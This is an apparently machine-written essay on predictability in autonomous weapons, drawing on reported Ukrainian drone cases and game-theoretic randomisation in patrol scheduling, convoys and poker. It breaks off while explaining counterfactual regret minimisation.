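# Predictability and military advantage in autonomous systems

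## What predictability means, and to whom

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. People still decide whether to launch it and roughly where to send it, but its sensors and software then determine which object it strikes and when. Armed forces want such weapons partly for their speed and numbers, and partly because they keep working when jamming cuts the radio link to a pilot.

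An opponent can learn and exploit the behaviour of an autonomous weapon that acts the same way every time, but a weapon whose own commander cannot foresee what it will do is hard to control or use lawfully. Whether one system can avoid both problems depends on what "predictable" means and on who is doing the predicting.

### Autonomy, and two cases from Ukraine

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a definition close to the one above. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that, under this definition, sensors detect features such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile that people set beforehand. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC concludes that the user does not choose, or even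 know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. By definition, then, these weapons are somewhat unpredictable to their owner. The US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same wording. After discussing these weapons at the United Nations for twelve years, states agreed on a descriptive text in early September 2026 but have not yet published it.

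Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine fall outside the definition. An operator finds and designates a target, and software only holds the lock for the final seconds of flight. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone seems to have gone further. About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that one of them failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target, and three civilians died.

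The deaths are not in doubt, but the drones' autonomy is inferred. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, lists the evidence Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators gave for it. The drones carried cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a cheap minicomputer made by Nvidia, which confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Ukrainian specialists say the computer's unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack.

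Radio silence and a missing antenna are weak evidence of target selection by themselves, since a drone that flies blindly to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. A camera could be used only for navigation. The case for target selection therefore rests mostly on the code, and the only people known to have read it belong to one side of the war. Reporters saw and photographed two other wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Investigators believe that drone was looking for propane tanks.

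The second case has much weaker support. On 10 June 2026 a report surfaced that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched for and struck targets with no link to any person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a single source, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Nobody watched the strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and someone concluded from their pictures that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

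### A relation between a system and an observer

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can answer the question of what it will do. A developer with years of test data, a commander with a two-page briefing and an enemy who has watched forty attacks will answer that question differently for the same machine. Predictability is how well a given observer can say in advance what a system will do or cause.

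The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how Russia's fleet could become more predictable to Ukraine without changing. Before Ukrainian specialists opened the drone's unencrypted module, they could only guess what such a drone would look for. Afterwards, if their account is right, they knew the categories of target it looked for and the images it used to stay on course.

When the prediction is made also matters. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by a group centred on Valencia and Cambridge, considers a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination and asks whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. A good explanation afterwards does not answer that question. Taddeo and colleagues also focus on what can be foreseen at deployment, and they insist that what they call the predictability problem covers correct outcomes as well as errors. They argue that no developer can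 allow for every source of error across so many stages of design and use, and that even an error-free system may produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen when it went into service. Better engineering would therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

### Technical, operational, and in its effects

Predictability also depends on what the observer is trying to foresee. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, operational predictability and the predictability of effects. The drone at the petrol station, as the reports describe it, can illustrate all three.

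Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs its task as it did in testing. For example, the software should find propane tanks about as often, and confuse them with other things about as rarely, as it did during development. Even a drone that works perfectly can lack operational predictability, because the operator does not know which tank it will pick, from what side it will approach or how long it will search. All of that depends on what the drone meets on the way. The effects can also be unpredictable, since an operator who knew the exact tank would still not know who was standing beside it. Poor technical predictability makes both the drone's operation and its effects harder to predict. A street that fills with people at an unexpected hour can make the effects unpredictable even if the drone does exactly what the operator expected.

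Predictability is different from reliability, though people often confuse the two. UNODA's *Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues* (2026) reports that speakers at a United Nations dialogue in May 2026 described technical reliability as a measurable property of a system under specified conditions. If a drone hits a tank in 90 of 100 trials, its reliability is 90 per cent, but that figure doesn't show which ten trials fail. If the drone fails exactly when a building stands in the way, an operator who knows this can foresee the failures and choose other targets. If the failures follow no pattern that anyone can find, the same 90 per cent is far less useful. A drone can also be perfectly predictable but useless, for example if it always flies into the first wall.

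*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. The first does worse as the road winds more, and the second as fog thickens, so a curve with one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting the performance of two others requires both variables. The last two show no simple pattern. An owner could keep the first car off winding roads, but an owner of either of the last two could only accept the risk or not use the car.

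Averages can also mislead when a task contains many decisions. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection system that judges single images with 95 per cent accuracy but needs up to thirty images to judge one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on an item that needs all thirty images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5 per cent. An inspector can then predict with some confidence that an error will occur, but not which image it will affect.

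Understandability is a separate property: whether a person can grasp why a system does what it does. A person can easily read a list of target categories in a drone's memory, but can't easily understand how a neural network concludes that a patch of pixels is a propane tank. An operator with a long record of trials may predict the drone's choices quite well without understanding them, and an engineer who understands every line of its flight control may still be unable to predict which way a gust will push it.

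### Where unpredictability comes from

The most straightforward source of unpredictability is deliberate randomness. A designer writes a random choice into the plan (game theorists call this a mixed strategy), and until the system makes the draw, even the designer knows only the odds. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons because it can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism". Such randomness is uncontrolled because nobody chose the odds and nobody can state them.

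Opaque learned behaviour does not require randomness. Stadelmann and colleagues explain it with a curve that a program has fitted through eleven data points. Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve follows the true one. Across a wide gap, no data constrain it, and a flexible model such as a deep neural network may swing wildly. The model still returns an answer there, with no sign that this answer is less reliable than the others. Developers usually freeze the model before they deploy it, so a classifier will generally give the same output whenever it receives the same input. The output is hard to predict because the observer does not know the curve. Developers estimate the curve's quality on held-back test data, and the estimate is good only as far as the battlefield resembles those data. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists poor data as a cause of unpredictable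 outcomes for the same reason.

The battlefield may well differ from the conditions in which a system was trained or tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on vehicles in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A changing environment is a separate source of unpredictability because it also affects simple, transparent systems. Everyone may understand how a heat sensor works and still not foresee what it will react to when the sun has warmed the rocks.

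The enemy causes some of the changes. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points to camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what a system observes, and to a further opening if the system keeps learning after deployment. Unlike the other sources of unpredictability, interference affects the two sides differently, because the side that sets out the decoys has a fair idea of what the weapon will do next, while its owner may have none.

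Finally, an observer may be unable to predict a system's actions because the system is more skilled than he is. A club player cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program, since he would then play as well as it does, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that people want AI systems to produce things that they could not produce themselves, so they can hardly demand to foresee each step. In this case the observer can predict the result but not the individual actions. The usual worry about weapons is the reverse, that the action may be easy to predict but its consequences hard to foresee.

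### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy, a quantity that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, puts a number on an observer's uncertainty about which action will come:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the observer assigns to action i, and the sum runs over all the actions the observer thinks possible. The unit is the bit. For a fair coin, both probabilities are ½, and the formula gives −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. For a loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The loaded coin is still random, but anyone who bets on heads will usually win. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. A drone that picks one of eight approach routes with equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the route.

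The probabilities, and therefore the entropy, depend on what the observer knows. In the loaded coin example, someone who doesn't know about the loading gives heads and tails equal odds and has 1 bit of uncertainty. The person who loaded the coin has 0.47 bits, and someone who has already seen how it landed has none.

Entropy measures an observer's uncertainty, which can differ from the accuracy of the observer's predictions. A commander convinced that the drone will take the northern road has almost no entropy about its route, but may be wrong. Entropy does not account for the stakes. A fair coin toss used to choose between two empty roads has 1 bit of entropy, as does one used to choose between a fuel tank and a bus. Entropy also depends on the level of detail being predicted. Each toss of a fair coin is as unpredictable as a toss can be, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will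 fall between about 470 and 530 about 95% of the time.

### Owner and enemy

The two observers that matter most here are the side that uses the weapon and the side that faces it. Adversarial unpredictability means that the opponent cannot, for whatever reason, foresee a system's actions well enough to exploit them. Whether or not the opponent can predict the system, its owner may or may not be able to, so there are four combinations.

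| | The enemy can predict it | The enemy cannot predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner can predict it** | A reconnaissance drone that flies the same circuit at the same hour every night | An uncrewed supply convoy whose commander drew its route by lot the evening before and kept the result secret |
| **The owner cannot predict it** | An attack drone whose recognition software the enemy has captured, studied and learned to fool with decoys, unknown to the owner | An attack drone searching for targets by learned recognition, in terrain unlike any in its training |

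Every commander would like to be in the convoy's position. The captured drone is the worst case, since its owner has lost control of it in a way that directly helps the opponent. The reports from Zaporizhzhia partly match this case: Ukrainian specialists could read the drone's target categories, and it hit a wall that its operators presumably did not mean it to hit. There are no reports that Ukraine has used this knowledge to divert later drones. Still, a system's place in the table can change quickly, and one wreck with a readable memory may be enough to make a whole fleet more predictable to the enemy.

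### The alleged trade-off

The view that military advantage and control pull against each other can be put as a short argument.

1. An enemy who can predict a system can exploit it, so unpredictability brings advantage.
2. What the enemy cannot predict, the owner cannot predict either.
3. Lawful and controlled use requires that the owner can predict the system.

So advantage and control conflict, and a force that gains one gives up some of the other.

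The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is false as a universal claim because the secret convoy is a counterexample. A defender can still make the narrower claim that, in the weapons armies are actually building, the enemy's ignorance and the owner's ignorance have the same causes. That is plausible for opaque learned behaviour and unfamiliar terrain, which make the weapon hard for both sides to predict. It is false for interference, which leaves only the owner uninformed. For deliberate randomness, whether the claim holds depends on who sees the random draw and when.

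The first premise needs qualifying. Unpredictability is valuable only where the enemy could have used the prediction and where each of the weapon's possible actions is of some use to its owner. An enemy who foresees an attack perfectly may still have no means of stopping it, and a drone that wandered out to sea at random would be unpredictable but would not threaten anyone.

The difficulty with the third premise is deciding what the owner must predict. Kokhanovskyy said of his drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is true, he could predict the outcome without knowing the order, timing or identity of the targets. It would also be a reason never to use such a weapon where a civilian might come into view, so predictability alone does not make a weapon's use lawful. The law requires commanders to anticipate the effects of an attack, but not necessarily every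 turn a drone makes. The requirement is also a matter of degree. Taddeo and colleagues propose reducing the predictability problem, as safety engineers reduce other risks, until it is "as low as reasonably practical", with a lower acceptable threshold the graver the decision a system supports. They add that this framework would not suffice by itself. Their eight recommendations include shared standards, certification schemes that assess predictability, and audits of the whole team of people and machines.

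The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes a bolder claim than any of the three premises. Its web page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* calls these weapons "unpredictable by design" and states that their makers program them to behave unpredictably so that they stay one step ahead of enemy systems. The Institute presents this as a fact about the weapons in general, but it offers no evidence and names no system, manufacturer or test. The next paragraph, on escalation, cites the research organisation RAND and a US national commission on AI, among others, but the cited passages concern the speed of autonomous systems and the complexity of their interactions, not what programmers intend.

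Just before this claim, the same page gives a better-founded reason for unpredictability, which is that learned algorithms interact with a changing battlefield. Unpredictability of this kind is a side effect that a manufacturer would normally want to remove. The cases from Ukraine fit this explanation better than the Institute's claim. According to published accounts, the Russian drone had a fixed destination, stored images for navigation and a list of targets, and nobody who read its code has reported a random choice in it. However, press summaries of captured software are weak evidence, and some manufacturers may have built randomness into their weapons. They could have a good reason to do so against an opponent who studies a system and adapts to it.

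## Why randomising helps against an opponent

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. It shows when an owner can gain by making a system act at random, how much the owner can gain, and which odds to use.

### Two routes and one interceptor

Suppose a drone can reach its target by route A or route B. The enemy has a single interceptor and can cover only one of the routes. The drone's chance of getting through depends on what both sides choose:

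| | Interceptor covers A | Interceptor covers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone flies A** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Drone flies B** | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Route A is the best way in if the interceptor is elsewhere, and the worst if the interceptor is waiting there. The outcome on Route B varies less.

"Always fly A" is a pure strategy, a plan that fixes one action for every situation a player may face. If the owner follows it, the enemy will eventually notice and cover A, and the drone will then get through only 20% of the time. Always flying B guarantees 40%, which is the best a pure strategy can do against an enemy who will find out which one the owner is using.

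A mixed strategy can do better. Say the drone flies A with probability p and B the rest of the time. If the interceptor covers A, the drone's overall chance is

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

and if the interceptor covers B, it is

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

Raising p, the probability of flying route A, lowers the drone's chance if the interceptor is on A and raises it if the interceptor is on B. A careful owner plans for the worse of these two chances, so he does best by choosing p to make them equal. Setting 0.8 − 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.5p gives p = 4/11, which makes both chances 32/55, or about 0.58. Randomising therefore raises the guaranteed chance from 0.40 to about 0.58 with the same drone, routes and interceptor.

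The interceptor's crew can do the same calculation. If they cover A with probability q, a drone on A gets through with probability 0.9 − 0.7q and a drone on B with probability 0.4 + 0.4q. These are equal at q = 5/11, where both are again 32/55, or about 0.58. So the owner can guarantee the drone at least this chance of getting through, and the crew can keep the chance from being any higher.

Both calculations end at the same number because of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to every zero-sum game (a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss) with two players and finitely many actions. If M is the table of results, x the drone owner's probabilities and y the interceptor's, then

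maxₓ min_y xᵀMy = min_y maxₓ xᵀMy

On the left, the owner chooses his probabilities and the enemy replies knowing them. On the right, the enemy chooses first and the owner replies. Both orders give the same result, called the value of the game, which is the average result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If neither side randomises, the two results differ in this example. The owner can guarantee only 0.4, while the interceptor's best fixed plan, always covering A, still lets the drone through 80% of the time on B. The result then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on who guesses better.

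The theorem also shows that the owner must hide the draw, meaning the route randomly chosen for tonight's flight, but can publish the figure 4/11. Publishing it loses nothing because he worked out the guarantee against an enemy who already knew it. If the draw leaks every time, the interceptor is always on the right route and the drone's chance falls to 4/11 × 0.2 + 7/11 × 0.4, or about 0.33. That is worse than the 0.40 from openly flying B every night, because the random plan sometimes sends the drone down the more dangerous route with the interceptor waiting.

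### How much randomness, and when none helps

The best odds are not the most random ones. The table compares four plans by their worst case and their entropy.

| Plan | Chance if A is covered | Chance if B is covered | Guaranteed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 bits |
| Always B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| A with probability 4/11 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.95 bits |

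Choosing between the two routes with a fair coin makes the drone as unpredictable as possible, but an enemy who knows about the coin will cover A and hold the drone to 0.50. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the value of the game when the opponent responds as well as possible. The even split has an exploitability of about 0.08, always flying B about 0.18, and always flying A about 0.38. The best plan favours B because an interception there is less likely to succeed.

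Randomising gains nothing if one action is best whatever the enemy does. If permanent fog on route B made the interceptor useless there, so that the drone got through 95% of the time whether or not the enemy covered that route, B would beat A in both columns. Predicting the drone perfectly would not help the enemy, and any flight along A would lower the drone's chances.

Randomising also gains nothing against an enemy who doesn't adapt. If the interceptor's crew toss a fair coin every night and never look at their results, a drone on A gets through 55% of the time and a drone on B 60%. The owner should then fly B every night, which does slightly better than the 58% he could guarantee against a clever enemy. Similarly, *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020), a study of how to guard a network, mentions earlier research on a case where a sensor reports attacks and, in certain conditions, the best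 patrol is to stay in one place until the sensor reports one.

Enemies who learn slowly fall between these extremes. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, model an attacker who probes servers and learns a little each time. With their standard settings, the first probe of a server succeeds about 5% of the time and the tenth about 39%. The defender can wipe and reinstall a server, which erases all the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven rounds. Constant reinstalling would keep the servers secure but unusable, so the defender should reinstall only when erasing the attacker's progress is worth more than the lost service.

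### Schedules that attackers can watch

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using game theory to schedule checkpoints and patrols in 2007, and the US Coast Guard followed. Both face what researchers call a security game, in which a defender with too few patrols to cover everything commits to a randomised schedule, and attackers can watch it for as long as they like before choosing a target. This is a type of Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

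The minimax theorem shows that a defender in a zero-sum game can commit first to a randomised strategy without losing anything. When the two sides' gains and losses do not cancel out, committing first can even help. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which the leader gets 2 if both players move at once, but 3.5 after openly committing to an even mix, because the other player then prefers a different reply. However, some attackers do not watch the defender first, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that a model with simultaneous moves may sometimes be more realistic.

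The Los Angeles system, ARMOR, schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. Before ARMOR, according to Pita and colleagues, the police alternated their checkpoints, a pattern that a patient observer could learn. Security officials also knew that asking officers to make up random schedules would not solve the problem, because psychological studies have often found that people are bad at randomising.

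ARMOR starts from the number of checkpoints or dog teams available and lists every way of deploying them, up to 784 for the dogs. For each pairing of a deployment with an attack, it assigns one reward to the police and another to the attacker. These rewards depend on the damage the attack would do, the volume of traffic at the checkpoint (heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to catch) and the type of attacker, since a well-financed terrorist can do more harm than an amateur. The game is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may value the publicity. The police don't know which type of attacker they will face, so each type gets a probability. The program then finds the probability of using each deployment that gives the police the best average result if every type of attacker knows those probabilities and picks his best attack.

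In the last step, ARMOR draws the checkpoints for each time slot at random, using the calculated odds. Suppose the police can set up two checkpoints on three roads, and roads 1 and 2 lead to much more valuable targets than road 3. A likely answer is to cover roads 1 and 2 together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers see the pair drawn and can force or forbid a checkpoint if, for example, they have fresh intelligence. Frequent overrides would replace the calculated odds with the officers' own habits, so ARMOR warns them when they force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one.

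The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, has scheduled boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. A patrol leaves its base, visits some of nine areas of the port, carries out a quick or a thorough activity in each and returns within a time limit (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). Risk analysts valued the targets by the economic damage and loss of life that an attack would cause. If stopping an attack on a target is worth 150 to the Coast Guard, failing to stop it is worth −50, and an activity stops half of all attacks, then that activity is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50 if the target is attacked.

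Many patrols visit the same areas in a different order and protect them equally well. PROTECT first calculates the best probability of choosing each set of areas and activities, then picks uniformly at random among the possible orders, which maximises entropy. It chooses the starting time the same way. It bases its choice of areas on the value of the targets, and maximises randomness only where, according to the model, this doesn't reduce protection.

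This confused some of its users. One complained that the schedule could not be random because one patrol area kept coming up. It came up often because its value was about ten times that of the areas the boats seldom visited. Another user noticed that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 in the morning or 4 in the afternoon. If one patrol a day starts at a random hour, the chance that any given hour never comes up in 60 days is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8%, so on average about two of the 24 hours will be missing.

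### Did the schedules work?

Most of the numerical evidence for these systems comes from their own models. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's odds with a schedule that gave every option equal probability. With one checkpoint and a 10–90 split between two types of attacker, ARMOR's expected reward was −1.72 and the even schedule's was −2.11. ARMOR was almost certain to score higher, because it calculates the best odds for the same payoffs used to score both schedules. In a more informative test, on one Friday, three dog teams with ARMOR's odds scored 1.37, while six teams spread evenly at random scored −1.47. If the payoffs are right, choosing the odds well improved the score more than doubling the number of dog teams would have.

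There is less evidence from outside the models. The police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), by the group that developed ARMOR, reports that seizures of firearms and drugs increased significantly after the police began using the system, and that internal evaluations led them to keep it for another ten years. It gives no seizure figures in its account of ARMOR, and says the system was especially hard to evaluate because security incidents are rare.

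An and colleagues compared real patrols in Boston before and after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. Earlier patrols peaked on one day of the week and nearly stopped on another, and the most valuable targets did not get consistently more visits than the rest. Under PROTECT, no day went nearly without patrols, and the boats visited high-value areas steadily throughout the week. This is good evidence that the schedule removed a pattern an attacker could have used, although the Coast Guard blurred the visit counts for security reasons.

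It is less clear whether PROTECT deterred anyone. A Coast Guard team asked to think like attackers linked to al-Qaida judged that deterrence had improved, but the published account doesn't give a number. Boat crews had documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, without using more boats. However, the crews also received better guidance on how to carry out patrols at about the same time, and the Coast Guard redrew its patrol areas, so the results can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

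Deterrence is hard to measure because its successes are attacks that never happen. Any schedule will have a perfect record at a port that terrorists were never going to attack. Counting arrests or seizures doesn't solve the problem, because the count rises if a schedule catches more smugglers but falls if it scares them away. More seizures could also mean that more people were smuggling.

Where offences are common, researchers can compare security schedules properly. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) says that the evaluation of ARMOR and similar systems "could be quite limited", and describes a field trial of TRUSTS, a related program that schedules fare inspections on public transport. The improvement over competing schedules was statistically significant, even though people had used real-time knowledge to improve the competing schedules. The trial shows that game-theoretic schedules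 can work against real offenders, but it is weaker evidence about terrorists, who may spend months preparing a single attack.

### Convoys and campaigns

A convoy that travels repeatedly between the same two places faces a larger version of the two-route problem. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, represent the ground as a network in which the enemy places one ambush. Each place j has a danger αⱼ, the losses the convoy would suffer from an ambush there. If the convoy passes through j with probability pⱼ, its average loss from an ambush at j is pⱼαⱼ. The planner chooses the probabilities that minimise the largest of these products, provided that a convoy which enters a place also leaves it. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

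If seven corridors are equally dangerous, the convoy should use each with probability 1/7, and an ambush will catch it one time in seven. The entropy of this choice is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If three corridors instead have dangers of 1, 1 and 0.5, the convoy should use them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so that its expected loss is 0.25 wherever the ambush is. If it chose evenly, the enemy could inflict an expected loss of 0.33.

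After enough convoys the enemy may work out these probabilities, but he still won't know which way the next one will go. How much this helps depends on how much ground he can cover. An ambush party that can cover a third of the front leaves the convoy about three real alternatives, however many tracks there are on the map. Varying the route also makes journeys longer. Boidot and colleagues found that a planner who considers only risk may send the convoy in circles through safe areas, so they add a small penalty for length. A large penalty would keep the convoy near the shortest path, where it would be easier to ambush.

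The planner also needs information about the dangers. The researchers interviewed former US Army personnel, who stressed how early a convoy can notice something wrong and how quickly it can leave. In the worked examples, however, danger depends only on speed. Near Fort Irwin in California, the program sends a car through the lowlands, where it can drive fast, and a person on foot through the hills. These are computer examples, and no convoy drove the routes.

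McCarthy, Dahan and White (2024), in *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, apply the same logic to a whole campaign. In their fictional war, a coalition defending a country called Isthia fights an opponent over 22 objectives, including a canal, two mountain passes and control of the air. Each side has an air, a ground and a maritime commander, and in each round every commander may attack or reinforce one objective. Chance decides the battles, with odds that depend on what each side already holds, and the result becomes the starting position for the next round. This is a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley extended von Neumann's theorem to such games in 1953, so each side also has a best mixed strategy for every position here.

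Very little of the best plan is random. From one starting position, the coalition's air commander always attacks the same airspace, and the enemy always reinforces it. The coalition's ground commander attacks the northern mountain pass 98.6% of the time and reinforces the southern one 1.4% of the time, so the coalition's entire set of orders has about 0.1 bits of entropy. The enemy's ground commander attacks the southern pass 90.6% of the time and the northern end of the canal 9.4% of the time, which gives about 0.45 bits. An observer who knew both plans could predict nearly every order and still gain nothing from it. If each side has only one commander and the objectives lie along a single line, the game solved in each round has a solution with no randomness.

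A change in forces can shift the odds abruptly. When the researchers gave the coalition another squadron of aircraft and better-trained infantry, the probability that the enemy would attack the canal rose from 9.4% to 97.7%. The coalition's best reply was to reinforce the canal 12.4% of the time and to send its navy to a different sea whenever it did. The two commanders therefore have to act on the same random draw. If each drew separately, they would sometimes reinforce the canal without sending the navy to the other sea.

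These results come from a model whose probabilities are meant to come from experts' judgement, and nobody has compared its plans with a real war. The results show that the best play in a complicated contest may need only a little randomness, and that a planner would struggle to guess where to use it.

### Enemies who do not calculate

The guarantee of an equilibrium strategy holds even though real enemies don't calculate their best strategy. A drone that flies A with probability 4/11 gets through 58% of the time against a skilled crew, an incompetent one or one that covers A out of habit, so its owner doesn't need to know how the enemy thinks.

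An owner who randomises may, however, miss an opportunity. If the crew cover A 80% of the time, a drone that always flies B gets through with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. An owner who has noticed the crew's habit could gain 14 percentage points by always flying B, but that is a pure strategy, and if the crew notice it and move to B, his chance drops to 0.40.

PROTECT assumes an attacker who tends to choose better targets but does not always choose the best one. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) describes it as one of the first systems in use to assume an attacker who is not perfectly rational. It uses a model from experimental economics called quantal response, in which the attacker chooses target i with a probability proportional to e^(λUᵢ). Uᵢ is his expected gain from attacking that target, and λ measures how consistently he chooses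 the better option. When λ = 0 he is equally likely to choose any target, and when λ is large he almost always chooses the best one. PROTECT sets λ to 1.5, so an attacker choosing between two targets whose expected gains differ by one point picks the better one about 82% of the time.

In simulations by An and colleagues, this schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker across the range of λ they considered realistic (0.5 to 4). Its lead grew when patrols did not go to plan. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker makes several targets equally unattractive, so a missed patrol at any of them creates a weak spot. The quantal-response schedule usually has only one weakest target. The developers write that choosing λ "remains a complex issue", and the simulations show that the schedule copes with a wrong λ. But the simulated attackers all followed the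 same formula with different values of λ, so the result leaves open how the schedule would do against people who reason in some other way.

A more serious weakness is that all these guarantees depend on accurate payoff estimates. Suppose the drone's chance on route B with the interceptor there is really 0.3 instead of 0.4. The 4/11 plan then guarantees about 0.52 instead of 0.58, and the owner may find out only by losing more drones than expected.

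## What machine players of hidden-information games show

Poker and similar games are good for measuring the value of randomising because their rules fix every payoff exactly, so nobody has to estimate how much a mistake would lose. They are imperfect-information games, in which players must act without knowing something relevant, such as the opponent's cards. Programs now beat the best human players at several of these games. The programs randomise, but they are also very strong, so it takes some work to tell how much randomising and general strength each contribute to their results.

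### A bluff with the lowest card

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second player can call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

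Suppose the first player has checked and the second player holds the jack. If the second player checks too, he will lose the chip he has already paid. If he bets, he can win only if his opponent folds a better card, so the bet is a bluff. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only his own strategy, the second player bluffs with the jack a third of the time and always bets with the king.

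When the first player holds the queen and faces that bet, it comes from a king three times in four and from a jack once in four. Calling therefore earns him ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 chip on average, and he also loses 1 chip by folding. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

If the second player never bluffs and changes nothing else, a bet after a check always means a king, and the first player can safely fold his queen. His best reply then loses 1 chip on average with the jack, breaks even with the queen and wins 7/6 of a chip with the king. The average is (−1 + 0 + 7/6) / 3 = +1/18. By betting honestly, the second player has turned an average gain of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18, so the exploitability of his strategy is 1/9 of a chip per hand. The same calculation works for other rates of bluffing:

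| How often the second player bluffs with the jack | First player's best average result | Second player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| One time in three | −1/18 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0 | 1/18 |
| Always | +1/6 | 2/9 |

Bluffing with every jack costs twice as much as never bluffing. As with the drone's two routes, deciding by a fair coin flip is better than either fixed habit but worse than bluffing with the right probability.

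The first player is uncertain partly because the second player bluffs at random and partly because he can't see the second player's card. A predictable action is harmless here as long as it does not reveal the hidden card. For example, the second player always bets a king after a check, but the first player can't use this without seeing the card, even if he knows it. In one of the first player's equilibrium strategies, he checks with every card, so the check is predictable but reveals nothing about his hand. He then randomises only when he holds the queen and faces a bet, which he calls a third of the time.

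### How a program finds the odds

Real poker has far too many situations for anyone to solve by hand. In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, a method by which a program finds good odds by playing against itself. In Kuhn poker it works like this:

1. Start both players with any strategy, such as equal odds for every action.
2. Take each situation that a player can tell apart from the others, such as "I hold the jack and my opponent has checked". For each action, work out the average result if the player took it and both sides otherwise kept to their current strategies. At the start, the opponent folds half the time, so a bluff with the jack earns ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, while checking earns −1.
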